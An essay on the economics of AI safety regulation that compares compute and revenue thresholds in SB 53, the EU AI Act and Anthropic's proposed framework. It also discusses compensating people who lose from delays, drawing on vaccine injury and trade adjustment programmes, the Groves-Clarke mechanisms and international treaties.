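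None of this helps a developer that wants to release a dangerous model. The developer may gain nothing from the rule that stops the release, but the rule is there to protect other people.

### Where the lines are

California uses computing power as a rough measure of danger and revenue as a measure of ability to pay. Under the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, all developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. Those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also write a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a large company can't avoid these extra duties by moving its models into a subsidiary with no sales. But a laboratory with billions from investors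 and no customers is exempt from them, however powerful its model is.

New York and Illinois copied most of this. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set with shared scope and definitions. Illinois added yearly audits, which begin in 2028.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for general-purpose models, presuming that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, whatever its developer earns. The Act also regulates high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, regardless of computing power. Small firms must still comply, but they can file simpler documents and face lower maximum fines. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A small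 firm with €2 million in turnover therefore risks a fine of up to €140,000.

In 2026 the EU also postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The rules for uses like hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices moved to August 2028. The delay temporarily exempts everyone, including large companies that could have complied on time. It spares firms from guessing at unfinished technical standards, but it leaves job applicants without the Act's protection for another 16 months.

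Two federal proposals would exempt different sets of developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties, covers only developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ in a framework published in June, but only for developers that also have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. The research budget test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no customers. Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

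| Rule | Computing power | Money | Position of those below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Smaller developers of such models report incidents and publish basic facts |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million | Much as in California |
| Illinois | Over 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million | No yearly audit |
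| EU, general-purpose models | Over 10²⁵ for systemic risk | No minimum | Documentation duties, with some relief for open-source models |
| EU, high-risk uses | No minimum | No minimum | Simpler documents and lower fines for small firms |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion in AI research spending | No duties |

A developer is exempt from the heavier American duties if it falls below either the revenue threshold or the compute threshold. One that earns $400 million from a model trained with 10²⁷ operations is exempt because lawmakers think it can't afford to comply in full, even though its model may be as dangerous as any on the market.

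### When lighter rules for small firms make sense

In 1985 the economists William Brock and David Evans analysed regulatory tiering, which imposes lighter rules on smaller firms. Paperwork and inspections cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one, but a small factory usually emits less smoke. Making it comply may therefore cost society more than the harm from the smoke it would prevent, in which case the regulator does better to exempt it. But tiering also leads some firms to stay small to keep the exemption.

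The argument depends on harm growing with the size of the firm. That is true of smoke and many ordinary AI products, but it may not be true of catastrophic risk. Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and halves a model's expected annual harm. A chatbot that gives bad advice to a few thousand people might cause $200,000 of harm a year, so the test would prevent only $100,000 of it. A model with a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion epidemic has an expected annual harm of $100 million, so the test would prevent $50 million, whether the developer has ten employees or ten thousand.

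| Developer | Expected harm without the test | Harm the test prevents | Net gain from requiring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company whose model could help make a pathogen | $100 million | $50 million | $48 million |
| Start-up with an advice chatbot | $200,000 | $100,000 | −$1.9 million |
| Start-up whose model could help make a pathogen | $100 million | $50 million | $48 million |

Exempting the start-up with the chatbot saves society $1.9 million. Exempting the other start-up saves $2 million but exposes everyone else to $50 million of expected harm. If paying for the test would bankrupt that start-up, the public would be much better off covering the cost than waiving the test.

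Economists have most closely studied how firms respond to size thresholds in France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. A firm that reaches that size has to set up a works council and take on other duties. Suppose these requirements cost €20,000 a year, and each new employee would add €5,000 to annual profit. A firm with 49 employees then gains by growing only if it adds at least five people at once, so many firms stop at 49.

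French firms take on extra duties at 50 employees, and a 2016 paper by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found far more firms just below that size than just above it. Using data from 1995 to 2007, they estimated that the duties cost affected firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would. They put the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP with French wages adjusting as slowly as they do, and at 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most, large firms lost less, and small firms gained because they could hire more cheaply without bearing the duties. Some firms may have misreported their size rather than limited it, since the drop at 50 is less sharp in payroll records than in tax returns. If so, the true loss would be smaller.

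AI developers probably won't hold down their revenue in the same way. Suppose the heavier duties cost $10 million a year, and a developer keeps 20 percent of any extra sales as profit. It would make more profit with revenue just under $500 million than with revenue between $500 million and $550 million. But a developer that doubles its revenue every year grows through that range in about seven weeks, so it would be foolish to stop growing to avoid that cost.

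Computing power is easier to adjust. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and get a model that is almost as capable. It could also start from someone else's published model. SB 53 counts the computing power a developer itself has used, so it seems to leave out a company that uses little computing power to modify someone else's enormous model. That helps a start-up that adapts a model to sort invoices, but it is worrying when a hobbyist strips the safeguards from a downloaded model, which also takes very little computing power.

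### The dispute over 10²⁵ operations

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16, 2026. The next day David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, objected to its threshold in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

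The argument resumed on November 30, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. Sacks replied that 10²⁵ operations is about a hundredth of the computation the leading models now take, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A rule at that level would also cover developers of much weaker systems, who could less easily afford to comply than the leading laboratories. In June, Sacks had told Fox Business, in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, that there was very little evidence of the catastrophe people want regulation to prevent. He also said that "every month counts" when the US leads China by six to nine months.

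Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on developers' choices, such as how well they test their safeguards and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. When many companies can build powerful AI, one careless developer could endanger everyone, so the rules have to be compulsory. Diario TI reports in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* that Amodei wants the rules to bind frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. Anthropic's framework has the same aim, so it adds a financial test to the 10²⁵ threshold.

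That financial test addresses much of Sacks's complaint. Computing power alone would be a poor basis for exempting start-ups. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations then costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise, and the cost falls as chips improve. But a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a modest research budget would have no obligations under the framework, even if it trained ten such models.

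The companies with most reason to worry are larger ones whose models are far from the frontier. A software firm with $600 million in AI revenue might train a specialised model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The firm is exempt in California, but the framework would cover it. More firms will be in this position as they add AI to ordinary software and more of their sales count as AI revenue. This is the most plausible reading of Sacks's "eventually", and lawmakers could address the problem by raising the revenue threshold over time.

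For such a firm, $10 million a year in audits and reports would be under 2 percent of revenue. A long wait for permission could cost far more. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that in August, Sacks compared a proposed body for testing models before release to a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Amodei does want regulators to be able to block a release that poses an unacceptable risk. The essay's separate waiting period of 60 to 90 days would stop a developer from using a much more capable new model to build its successor, but wouldn't by itself keep the new model from customers.

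Sacks's comparison with the frontier also leaves out how dangerous a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is. Regulating such models is wasteful if they can't help anyone cause a catastrophe, but if they can, the existence of models a hundred times larger doesn't make them safe.

Other supporters of federal legislation attacked the draft from the opposite side. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought it would leave people less protected from catastrophe than existing law does. Calvin objected that it would stop states from suspending dangerous models and make it very hard for the federal government to do so.

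### Whether large firms want rules that burden their rivals

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to serve its own interests. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made a similar charge after Amodei's November essay. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam argues that regulation for laboratories with large legal teams lets incumbents write the rules and then shut others out.

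The charge fits rules that impose the same fixed cost on every firm, because that cost can drive small firms out. But a rule that exempts small firms favors them at first. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026) counts only five companies that currently meet both of the framework's tests: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. If each of them pays $10 million and a start-up pays nothing, the start-up gains a small advantage.

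An exempt developer loses its advantage when it grows. Suppose developers keep a tenth of their revenue as profit. The duties would then take a fifth of the profit of a newcomer that has just passed $500 million in revenue, but 0.2 percent of the profit of an incumbent with $50 billion. Huxiu argues that under the draft bill, later entrants would have to build safety teams and reporting systems that the leaders already have. It adds that government buyers might copy the requirements into their tenders, which would favour Anthropic even where the law applied to nobody.

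CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A law that requires what the leading companies already do costs them little, so their support for it is weak evidence that they are willing to make sacrifices. Their support is also weak evidence that they are trying to harm small rivals, since such a law usually exempts those rivals.

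Anthropic has raised the revenue threshold in its proposals, which a company trying to burden small rivals would be unlikely to do. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, its earlier proposal, suggested covering developers with about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The 2026 framework raised the revenue figure to $500 million and added the computing test. A developer earning $200 million would have been covered by the earlier proposal but would be exempt from the later one unless its research budget were very large.

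Large companies don't agree among themselves either. Meta put $65 million into an AI campaign for the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to a report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, which presents the money as opposing regulation. If safety laws mainly protected the five largest developers, Meta would have little reason to fight them.

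Self-interest may have shaped the draft bill in another way. Baker Botts explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, concludes that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the harm threshold came from California law, that courts should guard against abuse of such a large power, and that the company was still working on the text.

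This high bar amounts to an exemption for large developers. It protects them from being stopped, which could cost them far more than $10 million, but doesn't excuse them from audits or reports. Small rivals lose little from this, but the public would bear any serious harm that wasn't large or imminent enough for a judge to act on.

Industry groups also argue that inconsistent state laws hurt small businesses most. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warns that some services might withdraw from states where it is too hard to comply. The examples there concern online safety, such as laws that require websites to check users' ages while limiting the data they may keep. Small businesses do face those laws, but the examples are a poor argument for replacing California's AI safety law,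 which exempts nearly all small businesses and closely resembles the laws in New York and Illinois.

### How long a line stays in the right place

A threshold fixed in 2025 can soon become outdated. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a score that costs $10 million to reach today would cost about $770,000 in a year and $59,000 in two.

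That figure mainly reflects the cost of using models, whereas the legal thresholds count the computing power used to train them. Training has also become more efficient, though more slowly by the best-known estimate. In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. The table shows how many operations a capability that needs 10²⁶ now would need later, at that rate and at Epoch's.

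| Years from now | Halving every eight months | Falling 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² |

On either assumption, a developer could soon build the model without reaching California's threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold would cover it for a little over two years at the slower rate and about eleven months at the faster one. Nobody has measured how quickly it gets cheaper to train a model that can help make a pathogen, so the rate for dangerous abilities could differ from both.

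As chips get cheaper, more developers cross any fixed computing threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations may therefore come to include dozens of harmless models while missing some dangerous ones. Sacks worries about including harmless models, and Anthropic acknowledges the other problem in its framework, noting that the computing power needed for dangerous models may fall.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what makes a model dangerous. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen stays dangerous after better models appear, so the threshold should fall as training gets more efficient. But a model that could hack into most systems in 2025 may be nearly harmless once stronger models have helped defenders repair the flaws it exploited. The threshold for hacking could therefore rise as frontier models improve, which means a single threshold can't suit both risks.

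Exempt developers can also undo what the regulated ones achieve. In *Skynet With A Press Office*, Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Some of the strongest Chinese models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, have open weights that anyone can download. Suppose a law makes the leading laboratories block some dangerous ability, and an exempt developer releases a model with that ability nine months later. If the rule would have been worth 145 to the five parties, spread evenly over three years, it is now worth only about 36. If it still costs 100, the parties lose overall. Even A, who values the protection most, would get a benefit of 15 for an equal share of the cost, which is 20.

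A nine-month delay may be more valuable than that if defenders use it to prepare. Software companies can repair flaws and governments can stock vaccines before the ability spreads. Without such preparation, the delay is worth much less.

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that new laws might then be necessary. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. If a change takes two years, the computing power needed for a given ability will have fallen about eightfold by then, even at the slower rate.

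Lawmakers could instead base the exemption on what a model can do, which Amodei prefers to a cap on computing power. Whether a developer has to comply would then depend on how dangerous its model is. But SB 53 directs the department to favour definitions that a developer can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. Computing power meets both conditions reasonably well. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until they have trained and tested it, and a developer that wants an exemption has a reason to test its model badly.

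A short screening test would reduce the problem. Suppose 200 companies each train a model above some low line, such as 10²⁴ operations. Giving every model the full $2 million test would cost $400 million. Screening them all at $50,000 each would cost $10 million, and fully testing ten of them would add $20 million. The total of $30 million is less than a tenth of the cost of fully testing every model. The screening would have to be good enough to catch the dangerous models, and somebody other than the developer should probably run it.

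As dangerous abilities become cheaper to develop, more of those ten models will belong to start-ups and hobbyists. A $2 million test would end most of their projects unless somebody else paid for it.

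## How losers could be compensated, at home and abroad

Paying for the hobbyist's $2 million test would help her without weakening anyone's protection, whereas exempting her from it would weaken protection. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, traces the idea of compensating losers to the economist Nicholas Kaldor. In 1939 Kaldor wrote that a government could tax the people who gain from lower tariffs and compensate those who lose income, so that nobody ends up worse off. A change can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test even if nobody compensates the losers.

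When the five parties share the bill of 100 equally, A, B and C could use their gains of 80 to cover D and E's losses of 35. But officials can't see these gains and losses. If they ask the parties, D and E have a reason to exaggerate their losses, and A, B and C to play down their gains.

### Schemes that reward honest answers

In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves each found a way to get self-interested people to report honestly what they would gain or lose from a rule. Each party states its gain or loss, and the rule passes if the total is zero or more. Under Groves's scheme, if the rule passes, each party receives the sum of what the others stated, or pays it if that sum is negative.

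| Party | Net result of the rule | Payment (sum of the others' statements) | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| C | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| D | −15 | 60 | 45 |
| E | −20 | 65 | 45 |
| Total | 45 | 180 | 225 |

E can't raise its payment by exaggerating, because the payment depends only on what the others say. If E claims a loss of 50, it still receives 65, but if it claims 70, the total falls to −5, the rule fails, and E gets nothing instead of a net gain of 45. Each party's own gain or loss plus its payment equals the whole group's gain, so each wants the rule to pass exactly when the group gains from it.

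The payments add up to 180, which is more than the rule itself costs, and the money has to come from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the scheme mainly because of this expense. A flat fee of 36 from each party would cover it and leave everyone 9 ahead. But officials could set the right fee only if they already knew the group's total gain, and to keep the parties honest they would have to charge it even if the rule failed. Parties can also collude. If A and B each overstate their gains by 1,000, each receives 1,000 more.

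Clarke's version is much cheaper because it pays nobody. It charges a party only if its statement changes the decision, and the charge equals the loss that the change causes the others. Without A's statement, the other four still add up to 5, so the rule passes anyway. It also passes if any other single statement is left out, so nobody owes anything. Officials learn that the rule is worth having, but D and E still lose 15 and 20 and get no compensation.

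If C valued the protection at 20 instead of 30, the other four parties' values would add up to −5, and A would have to pay 5 for changing the decision. That money would have to leave the group. If it went to D, for example, D could increase A's charge by exaggerating its own loss. Collusion is a problem too. If D and E each claim a loss of 100, the total is −120 and the rule fails. Either claim alone would have defeated it, so neither party changed the decision and neither pays.

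A government probably could not run either scheme across a whole population, because practical compensation depends on things an official can check, such as an invoice or a payslip.

### Paying for the test

A state can pay for a safety test without knowing what the test is worth to anybody. The $30 million scheme for screening 200 companies' models would cost about 9 cents per American, and start-ups and their customers would pay nothing extra.

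Taxpayers would pay instead. Suppose taxes split the bill of 100 among the five parties, A to E, as 40, 30, 20, 4 and 6. Their net gains would then be 20, 20, 10, 1 and −6. If D values the protection at only 5 because D is poor, D probably also pays little tax, and so no longer loses. E still loses, and if E is rich, E could lose more than under equal shares.

Public funding also lets the public choose the tester, whereas a developer that hires its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. Britain already does some publicly funded testing. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview and published its evaluation in April.

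The drawback is that taxpayers pay for something that developers should pay for under the polluter-pays principle. A legislature could instead charge the largest developers and spend the money on everyone's tests. If the five companies that currently meet both criteria in Anthropic's framework split $30 million equally, each would pay $6 million.

A subsidy covers only part of the bill. The small firm whose €200,000 profit became a €200,000 loss after it spent €400,000 on compliance would break even if the state paid half that cost, and would keep half its profit if the state paid three-quarters. But at three-quarters, an auditor who charges €100,000 more costs the firm only €25,000 more, so the firm has less reason to look for a cheaper one. A fixed grant of €300,000 would help just as much and still give the firm a reason to economise. Because the firm could also save money by skimping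 on compliance, someone would have to check the work.

None of this helps people who lose by going without. Nobody sends an invoice for a cure that came too late.

### The vaccine injury programme

Vaccination protects nearly everyone but seriously injures a very small number of people. *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the programme Congress set up in 1986 to compensate them. A 75-cent tax on each dose funds it. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault, only that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. If the injury is on an official list and appears within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. In exchange, claimants must normally use the programme before they can sue the manufacturer, and they give up the right to sue if they accept an award.

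About half of the petitions decided by August 2026 (13,310 of 26,670) led to compensation, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that keeps the programme's records. Claimants have received about $5 billion, an average of roughly $378,000 per award. For petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, the programme compensated about two people for every million doses distributed, and a million doses raise $750,000 in tax.

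About 60 percent of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The programme therefore probably pays some people who weren't hurt by a vaccine. That seems acceptable, because it also lets the programme compensate people who were hurt but couldn't prove it. But a decision takes two to three years on average, and the law allows only eight special masters, the officials who decide the cases. In the year to September 2025, lawyers received nearly a third of the $207 million paid out.

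A stricter American programme covers COVID-19 vaccines and other emergency products. Claimants must provide compelling evidence that the product directly caused the injury, and they have only a year to file. By June 2026 the programme had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, less than 2 percent, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The two programmes receive different claims, so the rules of proof may not explain the whole gap. But nearly three-quarters of the refusals were for missing the deadline or not sending medical records.

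A fund for people who lose from AI safety rules could likewise run on a small levy and a list of losses it presumes the rules caused. A levy of 10 cents a month on each of 100 million subscriptions would raise $120 million a year. People like the translation agency owner in Lisbon would pay some of it, because sellers tend to pass on a cost that grows with every sale.

Developers might also ask for the protection from lawsuits that vaccine manufacturers have. Congress granted that protection because it feared that lawsuits over vaccine injuries would cause shortages. A fund for people who lose from a delay would give Congress no similar reason to protect a developer whose model hurts somebody.

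### Workers who lost their jobs to imports

Lower tariffs make many people slightly better off, but some people lose their jobs. In 1962 Congress promised those workers income support, retraining and help with moving. Leibenluft reports that workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and that the government approved none of 26 applications in more than six years. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. Then the Reagan administration took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent over the next two years.

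The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme has taken no new workers since its authorisation ran out on July 1, 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). The US Department of Labor said the termination would affect nearly 100,000 workers a year.

Researchers disagree about how much Trade Adjustment Assistance helped the workers it reached. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, leaving aside any benefit from making free trade politically possible. Participants lost earnings while they retrained and had only just caught up with comparable workers after four years. The economist Benjamin Hyman followed workers for longer in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* Some government investigators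 approved far more petitions than others, and groups of workers were assigned to investigators almost at random, which Hyman used to estimate the program's effect. Approved workers earned $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end.

Hyman's result is more convincing than Schochet and colleagues'. Four years is a short time to recover the cost of retraining, and their four years included the Great Recession. Their comparison workers may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

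Wage insurance did better. It paid workers aged 50 and over half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $42,000 would get $4,000 a year. Leibenluft cites a study by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, who compared workers just above and just below 50. Eligible workers earned $18,000 more over four years, and the government got back more in revenue than it spent.

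But most of the losers got nothing. Imports from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. The programme covered about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Unions had called the programme "burial insurance" since the 1970s.

The tariff cuts lasted longer than the compensation for the people they hurt. A law that delayed AI could specify that the delay ends if payments to the losers stop. That would protect the losers, but it would also mean that a budget dispute could end a safety rule.

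Wage insurance would suit engineers who lose their jobs when a regulator stops a project, because their payslips show what they lost. For most other people, proving that an AI rule caused their loss would be at least as hard as proving that imports caused a job loss. Leibenluft, writing about workers displaced by AI itself, suggests that most help should be available to anyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. The same reasoning would favour better health care for all patients over a fund for those harmed by a delay to AI.

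### Identifying who lost from a delay

When the government withdraws an AI system, the people already using it are the easiest losers to identify. On June 12, 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5, which it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A company in that position knows who was paying and how much. Refunding three weeks of a $20 monthly subscription would cost about $14 per person. A scientist whose project stalled would have lost much more, but could show that the project existed.

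People waiting for an unreleased system are much harder to compensate. Suppose 10,000 people die of a disease during a delay, and the delayed system would have saved 200 of them, but nobody can tell which. The chance that the delay caused any given death is 2 percent, so every family's claim would fail under the vaccine programme's usual standard of proof. The fund could instead pay each family $5,000, which is 2 percent of the $250,000 that the vaccine programme awards for a death. The total would be $50 million, the same as paying 200 families in full.

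Someone would still have to estimate the 200, and many families might prefer that the $50 million went on treating the disease.

Developers are easy to identify, but they have a weaker claim to compensation, and paying them in full could encourage them to build models that a regulator is likely to ban.

It also matters who funds the payments. If A, B and C split the losers' 35 equally, each pays 11.7, and C's gain of 10 becomes a loss. If all five pay a flat tax of 7, D and E are still down 7 each. Charging the winners in proportion to their gains would leave nobody worse off, but nobody has the figures needed to do it. Since protection from catastrophe reaches nearly everyone, general taxation is probably the best practical substitute, with developers paying for tests and audits. But this would compensate only losers at home, since taxpayers in Illinois are unlikely to vote for a fund that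 pays people in Lisbon.

### Treaties that reward countries for holding back

Governments have occasionally compensated other countries for accepting limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire any and to accept international inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to help one another obtain it. All members, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

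Most countries without nuclear weapons have kept their promise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons got less than many of them expected. In the early 2020s the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical help fund had a target of about €90 million a year in voluntary contributions, or €600,000 for each of roughly 150 countries. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to supply India, which had built weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a country could get the technology without giving up weapons. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from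 about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty has given up its weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The reward also undermined the treaty's purpose. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving more peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes.

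The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had a better design. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply. In 1990 the members also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the added cost of switching to safer chemicals. If converting a refrigerator factory costs $5 million and saves $1 million in running costs, the fund can pay the remaining $4 million. These payments can be set without finding out what the ozone layer is worth to each country, which avoids the problem that Groves and Clarke were trying to solve.

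The Montreal Protocol has a fund that helps developing countries phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Richer countries offered $160 million for its first three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Staying out would also have restricted their trade, because members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members. Developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that runs the fund.

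Donors have largely kept paying, and in 2023 they agreed on $965 million for the following three years. The world has phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying substances the treaty covers, and the ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040. In 2018, however, scientists found unexpected emissions of a banned chemical, which they later traced largely to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery, which suggests that someone other than the recipients needs to monitor a payment scheme.

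AI would be harder to handle this way. An engineer can price a factory's switch from one coolant to another, but a country that agrees not to train powerful models gives up uncertain growth and influence, and has no invoice to document the loss. The nearest substitute is to use someone else's model.

### Offers to countries that don't build their own

In a 2025 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues distinguished three things that countries leading in AI could share: the resources for building it, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. Sharing chips or model weights carries the same danger as sharing reactors, because the recipient could use them to build what it had promised not to. Sharing money carries little of this danger. Sharing access to a model that runs on the owner's computers is also fairly safe, but the owner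 can cut off that access.

Other proposals offer a share of ownership. In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested modelling an international AI project on Intelsat, through which countries began jointly owning communications satellites in the 1960s. The same year, Bostrom proposed letting people anywhere invest in the companies developing the most advanced AI. Ownership is harder to take away than access, provided the host country respects foreign property. But buying shares takes savings, so Bostrom's plan would do more for Norway than for Malawi unless someone gave shares to poor countries.

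Some offers don't require abstention. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. The fund would amount to less than 50 cents per person in those countries, and they wouldn't have to accept any limit in return. The United States began a programme in 2025 to export packages of American chips and models to its allies, mainly to keep them from depending on its rivals. Chatham House describes a similar bargain in which countries offer data, energy or favourable treatment to American or Chinese companies in return for access, but warns that this doesn't guarantee those countries the best models in a crisis.

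A country thinking of giving up its own models for access to a foreign one would have to consider how reliable that access is. Suppose building its own would bring it 30 units of benefit a year, and using a foreign model would bring it 40. If there is a 10 percent chance each year of losing access for the whole year, the foreign model is worth 36 on average and the country should accept. If the chance is 30 percent, the foreign model is worth only 28, and the country should keep its own. The country might also need years to rebuild what it gave up if the supplier ended access, which the supplier can do within hours.

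According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the evidence was far too weak to justify a recall.

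American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, as Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reported on June 27. European users regained access to the two models around July 1, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026), after Anthropic agreed to look for risks, coordinate releases with the US government and report malicious activity. During the three weeks without access, France's research minister warned that the loss threatened work in mathematics and the sciences. French researchers had no vote on the order and took no part in the negotiations that ended it.

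An agreement to share access could require notice before access is cut off, or have a neutral country hold a copy of the model, though that copy would be another target for thieves. Chatham House would rather see middle powers, such as Britain, Japan and Kenya, bargain together and build joint teams to respond to cyberattacks, because the AI companies want these countries' business and have their own reasons to avoid a widespread breakdown.

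### Outside Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The restriction was voluntary, but it shows who a similar compulsory one might leave out. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

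Anthropic alone chose which organizations got access to Claude Mythos, and Fortune (2026) reported that many excluded businesses and governments were begging for access. In April Politico asked eight European national cybersecurity agencies about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Large American banks got access before European ones. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reports that the head of Germany's central bank wanted all institutions to have it, partly to keep competition fair. FinDev Gateway (2026) expects models like Mythos to put developing countries further behind in dealing with cyber risks, since many lack even a national cybersecurity strategy for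 finance.

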